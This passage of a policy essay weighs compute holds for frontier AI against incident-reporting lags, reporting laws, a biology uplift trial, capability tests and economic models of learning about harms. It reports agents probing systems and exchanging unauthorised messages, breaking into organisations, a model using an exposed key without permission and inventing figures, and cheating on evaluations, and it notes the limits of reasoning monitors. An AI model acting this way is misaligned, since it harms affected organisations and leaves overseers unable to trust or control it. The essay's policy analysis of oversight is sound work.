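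Some of the longest delays involve minor cases that OpenAI disclosed together on 16 September. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* gives the dates for a model that found an exposed access key, used it without permission, failed to get the data and made up the figures. OpenAI discovered this within ten days but took another 114 days to publish it. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* dates the oldest case to October 2025. This seems to match a case that OpenAI found on 25 May 2026, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. If so, it went unnoticed for about seven months. It did little harm, but a regulator trying to learn how often models act without permission needs the minor cases too, because there are too few serious ones to estimate a rate.

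### How much of a hold can anyone see?

A 90-day hold that began on the day of the Medicare breach would have ended on 17 September, when the responsible minister's advisers were receiving their first briefing and the prime minister's office did not yet know about the breach. A hold that began with the first wiki posts would have ended on 9 August, almost four weeks before the researchers published.

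These examples are generous to the hold, because they put the incident on its first day. If harmful events occur evenly throughout a hold of length H, and each takes a time L to reach the people who decide, then

share known at the gate = (H − L) / H,

or nothing at all if H is shorter than L. With a lag of four months, officials would know of a third of the events in a six-month hold and two-thirds of those in a year. The missing ones are the most recent. That is unfortunate, since people tend to give a new model harder and longer tasks as they come to trust it, so the last months of a hold may be the most informative.

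Companies may also do better than these dates suggest. Anthropic and OpenAI found many of their incidents in large reviews of old runs, so some of the lags mainly reflect when somebody decided to look. OpenAI has since put much more computing power into monitoring its models' written reasoning. When it reviewed the training run that contributed to the main Hugging Face model, its monitors found that unauthorised messages between agents and attempts to probe the system had increased as training went on. The evidence was in the logs in May and June, so better monitoring could have found it weeks earlier. However, monitors are designed to detect behaviour that somebody has thought of, so a new kind of failure would probably still go unnoticed until a later review.

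### Incidents before release

The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. A minimum dwell time counted from public release would never have begun for this model. The agents on the wikis were apparently in training, and Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during tests. It is less clear whether the Medicare agent was being tested, but it was an internal model without the usual safeguards of a public one.

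Counting from the end of training would be better, but it would still have been too late for the first notes in May, which agents wrote during their training. It seems sensible to start the duty to watch for and report incidents when the training run begins, and to start the minimum period when the run ends. An incident during training would then still count at the gate.

Developers deliberately run some tests with weaker safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, was set to refuse risky cyber requests less often when it took part in the Hugging Face attack. A developer deciding whether to sell a model could fairly object that incidents in such tests exaggerate the danger to the public. The objection is weaker when the decision is whether to train a larger model, because that model will also spend its first months inside the company, where safeguards may be weaker and a failure can still reach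 outsiders.

### Incidents that nobody has found

The table gives lags only for incidents that have been discovered. An event from June 2026 that takes a year to come to light cannot appear in a count made in December. Epidemiologists face the same problem early in an outbreak, when the patients with the longest delays are not yet in the data, and they correct for it using what they know about earlier outbreaks. AI agents have hardly any earlier record, so the lags are best read as a lower bound.

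The list appears to be incomplete. Volunteers have traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including one for a high-school chemistry class, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Much of this is unconfirmed, and most of the sites have no known link to any company. OpenAI cautioned that its six September reports were not a full account of the cases it knew about, according to IANS's *OpenAI to publish reports on unauthorised AI behaviour as models hide mistakes*.

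The missing company names matter for a compute rule because a regulator who reads about strange edits on a school website cannot tell whether they came from a model at the current compute level, an older one or a copy somebody runs at home. Outsiders can find the event, but they usually need the developer's logs to connect it with a particular model.

### What reporting deadlines can shorten

England's interval between reopening steps included time for reporting. For AI, incident-reporting laws can shorten only part of that time, because their deadlines start when the developer learns of the incident.

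California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an authority such as the police. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred. The deadlines in the EU's code of practice depend on the type of harm. Companies that sign it have two days to make a first report of serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. These periods start when the company becomes aware that its model was involved.

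If OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach on 12 August and each rule had covered it, the deadlines for telling the authorities would have been as follows.

| Rule | Time allowed | Latest notice | Days saved out of 97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act | 72 hours | 15 August | 26 |
| EU code, serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 17 August | 24 |
| SB 53 | 15 days | 27 August | 14 |

Even the rule with the shortest deadline would have left a lag of 71 days, most of it before OpenAI had noticed anything. The deadlines would have made almost no difference in the Hugging Face incident, since OpenAI announced its part a day after discovering it. They would help most in cases like the exposed key, where the developer knew about the problem long before publishing it.

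However, most of these laws were not written for such cases. SB 53 counts an incident as critical if it involves death or injury from stolen model weights or from loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face attack might qualify under the last test, but the Medicare breach probably would not qualify, since it injured nobody. SB 53 also keeps the reports out of public records, so a timely report can inform the state's decision while independent researchers learn nothing from it.

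A deadline also depends on whose knowledge starts the clock. An OpenAI team saw the first agent messages in late May, but the company's leaders did not connect the activity with an attack until 20 July. If the clock starts only when the company "determines" that something happened, a slow internal process can delay it by almost two months, and managers have a reason not to ask. Starting the clock when any employee raises a concern would avoid this but produce many false alarms.

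OpenAI's voluntary rules address part of this problem. Under *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, any employee can flag a case. The company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need minor investigation within 12, but has set no timetable for complex ones, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the Hugging Face case would have gone on the track for complex cases. The most important incidents would therefore have no deadline. The EU code handles this better, with a short first report followed by regular updates while the investigation continues. After the wiki incident, Alex Bores, a New York legislator, asked whether it proved the need for mandatory reporting, Fortune (2026) reports.

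Governments can also cause delays. In Australia, the news took nine days to get from a public inbox to the prime minister's office, and the country's AI Safety Institute also heard only on the ninth day. A single office that receives every report and advises on the next compute step would remove most of that delay at little cost.

### A trial with 153 novices

Incident reports can show that something went wrong, but some important questions need an experiment, such as whether AI helps untrained people do dangerous biological work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) describes a randomised trial of this question, run in a real laboratory from June to August 2025. Researchers gave 153 novices tasks that together resembled the steps for producing a virus. Half could use AI models and the internet, and the other half could use only the internet.

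In the AI group, four of 77 people (5.2%) completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of 76 (6.6%) in the other group. With so few successes, the rough 95% range for the difference is wide, from about nine percentage points worse with AI to six points better. A six-point gain would have nearly doubled the success rate. The trial would have needed about 630 people, four times as many as it had, for an 80% chance of detecting a true doubling.

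Other measures in the trial slightly favour the AI group, which did better on four of the five individual tasks. In growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference that just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial suggests that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but may have helped them a little.

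The results came out in February 2026, eight months after the trial began and about six after it ended. Between the end of August and the middle of February, three companies released at least seven new frontier models: OpenAI's GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex; Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6; and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5 had appeared while the trial was still running. The trial was well designed, but the companies had already replaced the models it tested by the time the results were published. No similar trial of 2026 models seems to have appeared since.

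A hold on compute would make such a trial more useful. If the training limit had stayed the same from June to February, the newest models at publication would have differed from those in the trial mainly through better algorithms and later training. Better algorithms would have roughly doubled effective compute over those eight months, and a 4x compute step on top of that would have raised the total increase to about eightfold.

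Eight months is also longer than many proposed holds, but some of that time could be cut. Researchers could agree on their methods with the regulator beforehand, recruit participants before the new model arrives, and give officials the main result in confidence before writing the paper. The laboratory work is harder to shorten, since cells take time to grow and novices need time to fail and try again. If the laboratory work took as long as before and the analysis took one month, the trial would take about four months. A second trial could reuse the same tasks with the next model to test whether the help from AI had grown.

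### Tests that models outgrow

Research on AI abilities is also delayed because tests become too easy to measure newer models accurately. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated its time horizon only as "at least 16 hours".

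That is still useful to a regulator that only needs to know whether a model has passed a threshold of, say, eight hours. But a regulator that wanted to know how far a hold had slowed progress could not tell a model with a horizon of 20 hours from one with 60. On the longest tasks, small choices about scoring can also matter more than the difference between one model and the next. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was either 11 hours or more than 270, depending on how METR counted cheating.

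New tasks take time to build because someone has to measure how long each takes a person. If METR wanted 50 new tasks of about 40 hours each and had two experts do every one, the work would take 4,000 skilled hours, which is about two years for one person or five weeks for twenty. Unlike the time a harm takes to appear, this delay depends mostly on money and on how early the work begins. A government that plans to raise the limit in steps could commission the tests for each level while developers are still training the models.

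### What researchers need during a hold

Time alone would not have produced most of the evidence described here. The researchers who found the wiki posts used public pages, but others needed the developer's cooperation. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. They published on the same day as OpenAI, 37 days after the company traced the attack to its own models, which is quick for an independent inquiry.

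The inquiry was fast partly because its scope was narrow. OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). This left out May and June, when the agents first learned to exchange messages, and the week after 13 July, when they turned to OpenAI's own internal systems. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where noted in its report. Still, by looking at a single week, investigators can describe how the agents behaved during the attack but can hardly explain where that behaviour came from.

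According to The Decoder, METR wants full investigations to establish whether particular training runs rewarded the behaviour, whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances, and whether the developer's planned fixes address the cause, and it admits that this could take weeks or months. A 60-day hold might end before researchers had even agreed on terms of access. A rule could start the hold only once researchers have access, so that a developer who took two months to let them in would wait two months longer for the next step.

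Funding also has to be in place early, because a research group that applies for a grant on the first day of a six-month hold may not receive the money until the hold is nearly over. A larger version of the biology trial or a new set of 40-hour tasks would cost far more than most academic groups can spend at short notice. A levy on the developers could pay for a standing programme, as long as the developers did not choose the researchers.

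The models also have to remain available. After the attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype mainly responsible and restricted researchers' access to it. This was a sensible security measure, but it means outsiders cannot easily test whether the prototype's behaviour came from a particular part of its training. Companies also retire public models to free chips for newer ones. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it releases publicly for as long as the company exists. Preserving the weights makes later research possible, but only if researchers can run the model.

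During a hold, researchers would need working copies of at least the current model and its predecessor, and the company would have to leave them unchanged. Without the older model, researchers could not tell whether a fault was new. For a dangerous prototype, the developer could run the researchers' experiments on isolated machines and return the results. This would be slower than direct access but much better than losing the evidence.

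## Whether waiting or use does the teaching

A hold is useful only if evidence about harm appears while it lasts, and economists disagree about what makes it appear. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) assumes that society learns about the risks of a new technology simply because time passes. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) replies that people may have to use a technology before its harms show. If a year passes without a disaster but hardly anyone has used the new models, that is good news under Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption but very weak evidence of safety if Gans is right.

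### Learning as time passes

Acemoglu and Lensman describe an economy with many sectors, each using either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows at the start whether the new technology will eventually cause a disaster. If it does, every sector using the new technology suffers damage, and some cannot switch back.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in their example |
|---|---|---|
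| μ | Belief that a disaster will eventually happen | 20% at the start |
| λ | Yearly rate at which the disaster arrives, if there is one | 0.05, or 20 years on average |
| η | Chance that a sector using the new technology cannot switch back | 50% |
| Q_O, Q_N | Quality of the old and new technologies | Equal at the start |
| g_O, g_N | Their yearly growth rates | 2%; 2.6% or 3.8% |
| α | How well the new technology suits a sector | 1 |
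| h | Yearly damage after a disaster, as a multiple of Q_N (δ in the original) | 1 to 5, depending on the sector |
| ρ | Rate at which society discounts the future | 4% a year |

While no disaster happens, the belief falls according to

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ).

The equation is easier to use with odds, because each quiet year multiplies the odds of a disaster by e^(−λ), or 0.951 with these numbers. A belief of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, falls to 19.2% after one quiet year and 16.3% after five. It takes 16 quiet years to fall to 10%. A quiet year lowers the belief so little because, even if a disaster is certain to come eventually, there is a 95% chance that it will not come this year.

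The result depends heavily on λ. The table keeps the same 20% starting belief and varies the average time a disaster would take to arrive.

| Quiet period | Disaster takes 20 years on average | 5 years | 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 19.8% | 19.2% | 16.3% |
| 1 year | 19.2% | 17.0% | 8.4% |
| 5 years | 16.3% | 8.4% | 0.2% |

So a quiet year is reassuring only about dangers that would show within a year or so.

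Acemoglu and Lensman then ask when a sector should adopt the new technology. With the terms rearranged, their condition is

αQ_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (h − α)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)].

The left side is what the sector gains this year by switching. On the right, μλ is the chance per year that the disaster arrives, and η is the chance that the sector is then stuck. The bracket is the loss from being stuck, which is the old technology's lost output plus the net damage from the new one, both added up over all future years.

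Faster growth can call for slower adoption because of the last term. Damage grows with the technology's abilities, so the damage to a sector that cannot switch back increases each year. The total is about 71 times the first year's net damage at 2.6% growth and 500 times at 3.8%. If the new technology already produces 50% more than the old one and a disaster would cause damage of twice its output, society should adopt the slower-growing technology once the believed probability of a disaster falls below 12.7%, but should adopt the faster-growing one only below 2.5%. A short delay also loses a smaller share of the benefits when growth is fast, because most of them lie far in the future.

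In their example, full adoption takes about 40 years for the slower-growing technology and almost 60 for the faster one. In the published version, these figures assume a 20% initial belief, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. Acemoglu and Lensman doubled the estimate to include lesser disasters.

These delays are long partly because the two technologies start out equally good, so society gives up nothing by waiting at first. Solving the condition shows that the first sectors adopt after about 18 years with the slower-growing technology and after about nine with the faster one, which pulls ahead of the old technology sooner. The faster one then spreads more slowly, and its adoption falls behind that of the slower-growing one after about 22 years. A technology that was already better at the start would justify earlier adoption. When damage is small enough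 that the new technology remains worth using after a disaster, the effect of growth reverses, and faster growth favours faster adoption.

### Learning only from use

Gans uses the term "lab learning" for the assumption that society can learn about a technology without adopting it. He thinks the assumption suits products that behave the same way in a laboratory as in the world, but suits AI less well when the harm depends on how people respond. For example, generative AI may make students harder to assess and so discourage them from working, but it may also give them new ways to learn. A laboratory study could find the immediate effect but miss how schools and students adapt.

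His model has two periods. Let x be the share of possible use that takes place in the first period, from 0 to 1. If the technology is harmful, the chance that the harm shows is also x. If no harm shows, the belief that it is harmful becomes

μ′ = μ(1 − x) / [μ(1 − x) + 1 − μ].

If the initial belief is 20% and half of all possible use takes place without visible harm, the new belief is 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.8), or 11.1%. With the numbers in Acemoglu and Lensman's example, the same drop would take almost 14 quiet years. With no use, the belief stays at 20% however long the period lasts. Gans does not specify the period's length, so the formula cannot be used to calculate how many months a hold needs.

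Whether society should hurry depends on whether it can stop. Let each unit of use bring a benefit b and, if the technology is harmful, a larger damage d. A discount factor δ, slightly below 1, gives the second period a little less weight. If people can abandon the technology after discovering harm, full use in the first period is worth b − μd on average. It also reveals the truth, so people continue only if the technology is harmless, which adds δ(1 − μ)b. The total is

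b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b,

and it is positive when

μ < (1 + δ)b / (d + δb).

Gans's January 2024 draft has a minus sign in the denominator, which seems to be a mistake because it contradicts the payoff in the same proof. With b = 1, d = 3 and δ = 0.9, correcting the sign lowers the threshold from 90% to 49%. At a belief of 60%, full use is acceptable under the printed formula but loses 0.44 on average.

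Without learning, society should adopt the technology only if its belief that the technology is harmful is below b/d, or 33% in this example. Learning from reversible use can justify trying a technology even when the expected immediate payoff is negative. At a belief of 40%, society expects to lose 0.2 in the first period but gain 0.54 in the second, because it will continue only if the technology proves harmless.

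If people cannot abandon the technology, the expected value of starting with a share x becomes

(x + δ)(b − μd) + δμ(d − b)x(1 − x).

The second part is the value of learning. It is zero when x is 0, because nobody learns anything. It is also zero when x is 1, because people learn the truth too late to act on it. It is greatest at half use, so a partial start can be best. The best share is

x = 1/2 + (b − μd) / [2δμ(d − b)],

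as long as this lies between 0 and 1 and starting is better than never using the technology at all. The draft's printed formula for this share also looks wrong, but the correct one follows directly from Gans's own payoff. The table uses the same values of b, d and δ as before.

| Initial belief in harm | Best first-period use with no learning | If use is reversible | If use is irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
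| 20% | Full | Full | Full |
| 25% | Full | Full | 78% |
| 30% | Full | Full | 59% |
| 35% | None | Full | 46% |
| 40% | None | Full | None |
| 50% | None | None | None |

Irreversibility makes an optimistic society more careful, but a slightly pessimistic one should still try the technology on a limited scale. The range in which it should do so is narrow. In this example, the draft's upper limit works out at 42%, but the true limit is about 37%. At 40%, even the best partial start loses about 0.09 on average, while never starting loses nothing.

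The disagreement is smaller than it appears. Acemoglu and Lensman say they made learning independent of adoption for simplicity, and they accept that early adoption in a few sectors could be a useful experiment. *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024) recommends small-scale experiments rather than a pause, so that people find harms while they can still limit the damage.

### Holding the training size while use widens

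These models represent a compute step as one decision, but a government can limit the size of new training runs while letting more people use existing AI models. Wider use is also easier to reverse when the developer runs the model on its own servers, because it can withdraw the model within hours. Training a larger model creates a risk of theft, and a developer cannot recall a model that people have stolen or downloaded. Gans's reasoning therefore supports wide use of hosted models at the current level and more caution about training at the next.

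Combining the two kinds of learning gives a rough estimate of how much such a hold could teach. Suppose it lasts a year, the current models reach half of their possible use, and nobody sees serious harm. If time and use provide independent evidence at the rates in the two examples, the estimated probability of a disaster falls from 20% to 10.6%. Waiting alone would have reduced it only to 19.2%, so use accounts for nearly all of the change.

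But time and use may not work independently. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026), which models both kinds of learning together, allows for side effects that become visible only after people have used a technology widely and enough time has passed. The messages that OpenAI's agents left on public wikis are an example, since outside researchers revealed them only months later.

The kind of use matters as well. Gans allows x to mean the range of uses as well as their number, and a billion more casual conversations would add little to the range. A regulator could widen use by opening one demanding field at a time. Acemoglu and Lensman's "regulatory sandbox" is similar. Sectors where a disaster would do little damage may adopt the technology freely, and the others must wait until a set date, which works like a minimum dwell time for dangerous uses. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that,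 in their model, some version of this rule always improves on no regulation when firms bear only part of the damage.

A limited release may also reveal more than Gans's formula implies. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models a developer that first gives an algorithm to a limited group. The chance that this trial yields useful information is (m/κ)^a, where m is the number of users, κ is the number that would guarantee useful information, and a is below 1. With a = 0.5, a trial with 1% of κ users has a 10% chance of being informative, and one with 25% has a 50% chance. In Gans's model, 1% of possible use reveals an existing harm only 1% of the time. If small trials are this informative, a regulator can learn a good deal before many people depend on the model. However, Guerreiro and colleagues allow early harm to differ from long-run harm, so a successful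 trial may still mislead.

They recommend a two-stage policy in which the regulator first decides whether to allow immediate release or require a trial, then uses the trial's results to approve the algorithm or withdraw it. They cite Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave a restricted group access to Claude Mythos in April 2026, as an example of a company choosing a limited release itself. The policy does not specify how long the trial should last.

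Koh and Sanguanmoo's policy caps how much a technology may grow in each period, and the regulator adjusts the cap as evidence arrives. They prove that this adaptive cap gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator does not know what the firm knows or exactly how much risk it likes. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose using only its own information. If the firm stays below the cap, it has probably learned something worrying, and its caution helps everybody. If it wants to go faster, the cap stops it. They also show that, among policies with this guarantee, only the adaptive cap leaves the regulator with no reason to change course later.

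This supports raising limits in steps, but it supports a fixed minimum period less strongly, because a regulator with an adaptive cap could raise the cap early after good news. The proof also assumes that the regulator pursues society's interests throughout, which leaves out lobbying and political pressure. A minimum period is meant to protect the decision from that pressure, though it makes the regulator less flexible.

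Koh and Sanguanmoo add that, in hindsight, the 2023 call for a pause on giant AI experiments seems premature, because more powerful systems had caused no significant harm and had taught people a lot. They dated this version 2 June 2026, less than six weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. That attack did limited damage, but it shows that a judgement based on a quiet period can soon look less secure.

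All these models are limited as guides to the next compute step because they treat the technology as one thing that is either harmful or safe, so evidence about today's version counts fully as evidence about the next. Wider use during a hold would mostly reveal harms at the current compute level, so the regulator would still need to compare the old and new AI models directly.

### Why developers wait too little

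A firm deciding when to adopt the new technology makes the same calculation as society but counts only the damage it would suffer itself. In Acemoglu and Lensman's formula, this means replacing h with a smaller number. The benefits stay the same and the expected loss shrinks, so the firm adopts the technology earlier.

They illustrate this by having each firm bear only the square root of the full damage, so a firm whose sector would suffer damage of four times output counts only two times output. With the rest of their example unchanged, firms complete adoption about 13 years too early for the slower-growing technology and about 19 years too early for the faster one. Firms may also adopt in the wrong order. A social media company could profit from AI that spreads disinformation while most of the harm falls on democracy, so one of the most harmful uses could be among the first.

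Taxes could correct this if the regulator knew enough. Acemoglu and Lensman's ideal tax charges each sector for the expected damage its firms ignore, and it changes as the technology grows and a disaster comes to seem less likely. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) finds that making firms pay for harm after it happens often works better than banning a technology beforehand, because firms then consider possible harm when choosing what to develop.

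Guerreiro and colleagues object that developers may also be more optimistic than everyone else. Suppose society expects an algorithm to cause damage of 10 and its developer expects 2. If the developer must pay for any damage, it expects to pay 2 and releases the algorithm too readily. The regulator could correct this by charging five times the damage, but only if it knew exactly how optimistic the developer was. A required trial avoids this problem because the regulator does not need to know what the developer believes. Liability is also limited in the worst cases, because no company could pay for a worldwide disaster.

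Competition between developers makes them hurry even more. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models three competing companies in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), starting from the AI Futures Project's example of an 18-month takeoff with a 75% chance of catastrophe. In the model, if the companies followed a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, the takeoff would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 4%.

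Each company in the model loses 0.25% of the value of its prize for every month of delay. If it counted all the danger its speed created, it would accept another month of delay to cut cumulative hazard, the running total of monthly risks, by 0.25 percentage points. Because it counts only a third of the danger, it requires a cut of 0.75 points. But at racing speed, another month would cut the hazard by 8.3 points, so ignoring the others' losses cannot alone explain why the companies refuse to slow down. The remaining reason is their fear that a rival will win the market.

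Li Gan chose the strength of that fear, rather than measuring it, to match his assumption that racing companies spend half their compute on research. His exact figures are therefore weak evidence about real companies, but his reasoning explains why one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule for all of them. It also suggests that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six companies signed in September 2026, would not slow the race, because it provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed.

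### Extinction, rivals and self-improving AI

Acemoglu and Lensman, like Gans, treat a disaster as a loss that people survive. Sectors that can switch back do so, and society chooses again with better information. Extinction would leave nobody to use the lesson, so Gans's argument for speed is weakest here, because it depends on seeing the harm and then stopping. Acemoglu and Lensman also treat a loss twice as large as twice as bad, and they note that a society more averse to risk could reach quite different conclusions about growth and catastrophe.

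Both models have a single decision-maker for society, so they leave out rival states that might continue during a hold. They also leave out AI that speeds up its own development. Acemoglu and Lensman fix the new technology's growth rate in advance and require it to stay below the discount rate, because otherwise the value of the future becomes infinite. Their model therefore excludes explosive growth from automated research, although their reason for caution, that damage grows with ability, would still apply.

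*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) includes this feedback, in which better models speed up research. It also separates the danger of having a model of a given ability, which accumulates every month, from the danger of creating a stronger one. A pause prevents only the second. If most of the danger came from existing models and safety research achieved nothing, a longer pause would only add months of exposure. Waiting becomes worthwhile when researchers use the time to make current and later models safer. Koh and Sanguanmoo reach a similar conclusion when they extend their model to let people reduce a technology's harms over time.

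In Li Gan's example, a regulator wants to keep the risk of catastrophe near 1% a month and delay no stage of development by more than a year. The final model would be about 57 times too dangerous without new safety knowledge. Even if a company devoted all its compute to safety research, it would need at least 17 months to close that gap. The regulator cannot meet both goals if safety research is less than 57% as productive as the example assumes.

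A company can keep both by doing safety research first and developing the model later. Because compute keeps growing, a company that waits a year can match its original pace of development using an eighth of its compute instead of half, which leaves more for safety. At the assumed productivity of safety research, the version with the smallest loss to customers spends seven and a half months on safety before development begins, and customers lose about 4% of the value of five years of service. If the research is much less productive, a more cautious version still reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, but customers lose 13% of that value.

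These figures are again the AI Futures Project's judgements, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger. A regulator could begin to measure this by recording which known faults researchers fix during each hold and whether those faults return in the next model.
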